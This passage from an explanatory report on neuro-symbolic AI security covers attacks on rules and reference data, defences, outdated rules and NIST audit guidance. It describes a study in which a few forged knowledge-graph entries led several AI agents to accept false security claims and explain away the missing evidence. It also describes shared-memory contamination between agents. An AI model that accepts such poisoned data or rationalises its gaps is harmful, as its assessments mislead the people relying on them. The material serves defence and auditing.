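For one alarm in ten to be real with a single check, the team would have to cut the check's false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.008%. A test on 1,000 clean inputs is too small to confirm that rate. Even if it produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.008%, the team would have to test about 37,000 clean inputs and get no false alarms.

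### Attacks on the knowledge itself

The attacks described so far mostly alter the input or the training examples, but an attacker can also target the rules and the facts they depend on. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Parmar, 2026), as summarised by Corallo and colleagues, argues that neuro-symbolic systems are not inherently safe and divides their attack surface into five layers. The hospital assistant can illustrate these layers.

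| Layer | What an attacker might corrupt in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Neural perception | The model's reading of a request |
| Symbolic knowledge | The rule that only the treating team may see a record |
| Reasoning | The program that applies the rule |
| Orchestration | The software that sends every action through the check |
| Data | The care-team database |

Corallo and colleagues say that Parmar's paper offers a threat model but does not test how established systems behave under attacks on their training. Corallo and colleagues' own experiments cover only the perception layer.

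Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, measured what happens when an attacker corrupts the data layer. In their study, AI agents answered questions about a company's software by consulting a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. The graph had about 42 million items, including functions and the functions they call.

In one scenario, an agent had to say whether a program cleaned up user input before passing it to a database. Without that step, an attacker may be able to send their own commands to the database. At first the agent found no record of the step and said it could not confirm that the program did this. After the team added three false entries, the agent concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated". Its reasoning was sound, but the function it relied on did not exist. When the agent found no mention of the function in other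 records, it explained that not all code changes appear in such records.

The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each. When asked directed questions, the models accepted false security claims in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended prompts, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. Five of the six scenarios needed a total of 19 new entries, or 0.000045% of the graph, and the sixth needed only a change to one existing entry.

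GPT-5.1 rejected the false data every time when it came as text in the prompt but accepted it every time when it came through a tool, so testers should deliver the data the same way the real product does. The models never accepted forgeries below a certain level of skill and always accepted those above it, so a test that used only crude forgeries would have made the models look safe.

Attackers can also corrupt the notes that agents keep for themselves. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a classification of threats to AI agents, lists the contamination of shared memory, through which one false entry can spread from agent to agent. A rule that compares two agents' answers gives no protection if both agents read the same false note.

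### Protecting rules and reference data

The most effective defence that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested was the ordinary measure of giving agents read-only access to the graph. The agents had connected through a shared login that could also change the graph, and read-only access removed that route of attack completely. An attacker could still corrupt the software that loads data into the graph, so that software needs protection too.

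Letting the agents compare the graph with other sources reduced blind trust from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model. Adding a warning to the model's standing instructions had no effect. A "devil's advocate" that challenged claims without seeing other evidence objected to true claims as often as to false ones, so this kind of check adds alarms without helping reviewers identify false claims.

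Provenance, a record of where each fact or rule came from, makes such comparisons possible. In the software example, a program could check whether the function exists in the code. A hospital could compare its care-team database with the staff rota.

Changes to the rules need similar protection. Only a few named people should be able to make them, and a second person should approve each one after the team has rerun its tests. Deleting or loosening a rule needs the closest review, because the system then raises fewer alarms and nobody is likely to complain.

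A version history lets the team restore an earlier rule and find the decisions the system made while a false rule was in force. A person or a program still has to compare the versions and check unexpected changes, because the models in the graph experiments relied on an altered entry nearly 100% of the time even when the graph recorded its history.

### When a true rule becomes false

Rules also become false without any action by an attacker. Web traffic used TCP for decades, so a program that learned constraints from the 1999 network records in Sheatsley and colleagues' study might well have produced a rule that web traffic always uses TCP. In June 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force published HTTP/3, a version of the web's main protocol that uses UDP instead. A detector with the old rule would flag every HTTP/3 connection. If it also blocked them, most browsers would switch back to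 TCP, so users might never notice a problem and the rule might go uncorrected.

Reference documents also change. The publication notes for NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev and colleagues) show that NIST published it in March 2025, replaced the file with a corrected version on 1 April, and on 3 June reported an error on the page where the index of attack types begins. The index gives each attack an identification number, so a company that had copied those numbers into its rules would need to know which version it had used.

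*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that explicit knowledge makes such changes easier to handle, because small updates to a knowledge base can reduce the need for retraining and new data. The savings depend on where the knowledge enters the system. A team can edit a run-time rule in minutes, but it has to retrain the model if it used the rule as a training penalty or to generate examples for a classifier. Certificates that depended on the old rule also need recalculating.

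The clearest sign of an outdated rule is a rise in the number of legitimate inputs that break it. The team should count violations separately for each rule. If all the rules together cause 5,000 false alarms a day, random variation in that total is around 70, so 100 extra alarms from a new product could go unnoticed. If one rule normally causes 50 of those alarms, a rise to 150 is obvious. Other signs are reviewers nearly always overturning the rule's alarms, a sudden change after a software update, and a new edition of the document the rule is based on. An attacker could break a rule repeatedly to persuade the team to remove it, so the team should find the cause of the violations before relaxing the rule.

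Each rule should have a named owner who works in the field it covers and would hear about a change early, along with a deputy and a date for its next review. A network engineer could own the rule about TCP, and the hospital's records manager could own the definition of the treating team. The security team can run the tests, but it is unlikely to know that a ward has changed how it organises its shifts.

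*ActPlane* estimates that a rule written by an engineer costs $11. At that rate, writing rules for all 607 policies would cost about $6,700, compared with $17 using a language model. Neither figure includes maintenance. As a rough estimate, if owners spent 20 minutes reviewing each of ROAD-R's 243 rules twice a year, the reviews would take 162 hours a year, while examining the false alarms in the example above would take about 15,000. The reviews would therefore recover their cost if they reduced false alarms by just over 1%, assuming an hour of an owner's time costs the same as a reviewer's.

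### What a buyer or auditor should ask for

Two NIST documents bear on these questions. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks and mitigations. It is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, so a buyer has to decide what false-alarm rate to tolerate. A draft outline (NIST, 2026) links the attacks in the taxonomy to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The outline covers predictive systems, such as programs that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. NIST planned a separate volume on agents and expected to complete the series in 2027.

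The table compares the evidence worth requesting with the taxonomy and the controls that the draft names.

| Evidence to request | Support in NIST guidance |
|---|---|
| Results with true rules, wrong rules, no rules, and no rules but equal labels and computing | Weak. The draft includes developer testing and quality metrics, but names no such comparison |
| Attacks on the whole system by people who know the rules | Good. The taxonomy describes how adaptive attacks defeated published defences, and the draft proposes penetration testing |
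| Expected false alarms per day, and who will handle them | Partial. The draft includes monitoring and quality metrics, but names no false-alarm measure |
| The source, owner and next review date of every rule | Partial. The draft proposes provenance, accountability and traceability, but no control named for rule ownership |
| A list of who can change the rules and reference data, with a log of changes | Good. The draft proposes least privilege, change control, restrictions on who may make changes, and event logging |
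| Regular checks that stored knowledge still matches its source | Partial. The draft proposes integrity checks, which can detect tampering but not a rule that has become outdated |
| A description of what the system does when a check fails | Good. The draft proposes fail-safe procedures |

NIST is also preparing a broader Cyber AI Profile. The National Law Review reports that the preliminary version emphasises data provenance, human oversight and faster policy updates, and advises companies to review their policies more often. This advice supports regular rule reviews but leaves their frequency to the company.

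A supplier could have all the right procedures and still use a false rule. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes existing governance standards for mostly verifying processes and not whether a system's decisions are correct. An auditor should therefore also choose some recent decisions at random, including ones that raised no alarm. For each decision, the supplier should produce the version of the rules in force at the time and the facts the program used, then run the check again. The auditor can then ask an expert in the field whether those facts were true and whether the rule is still true.
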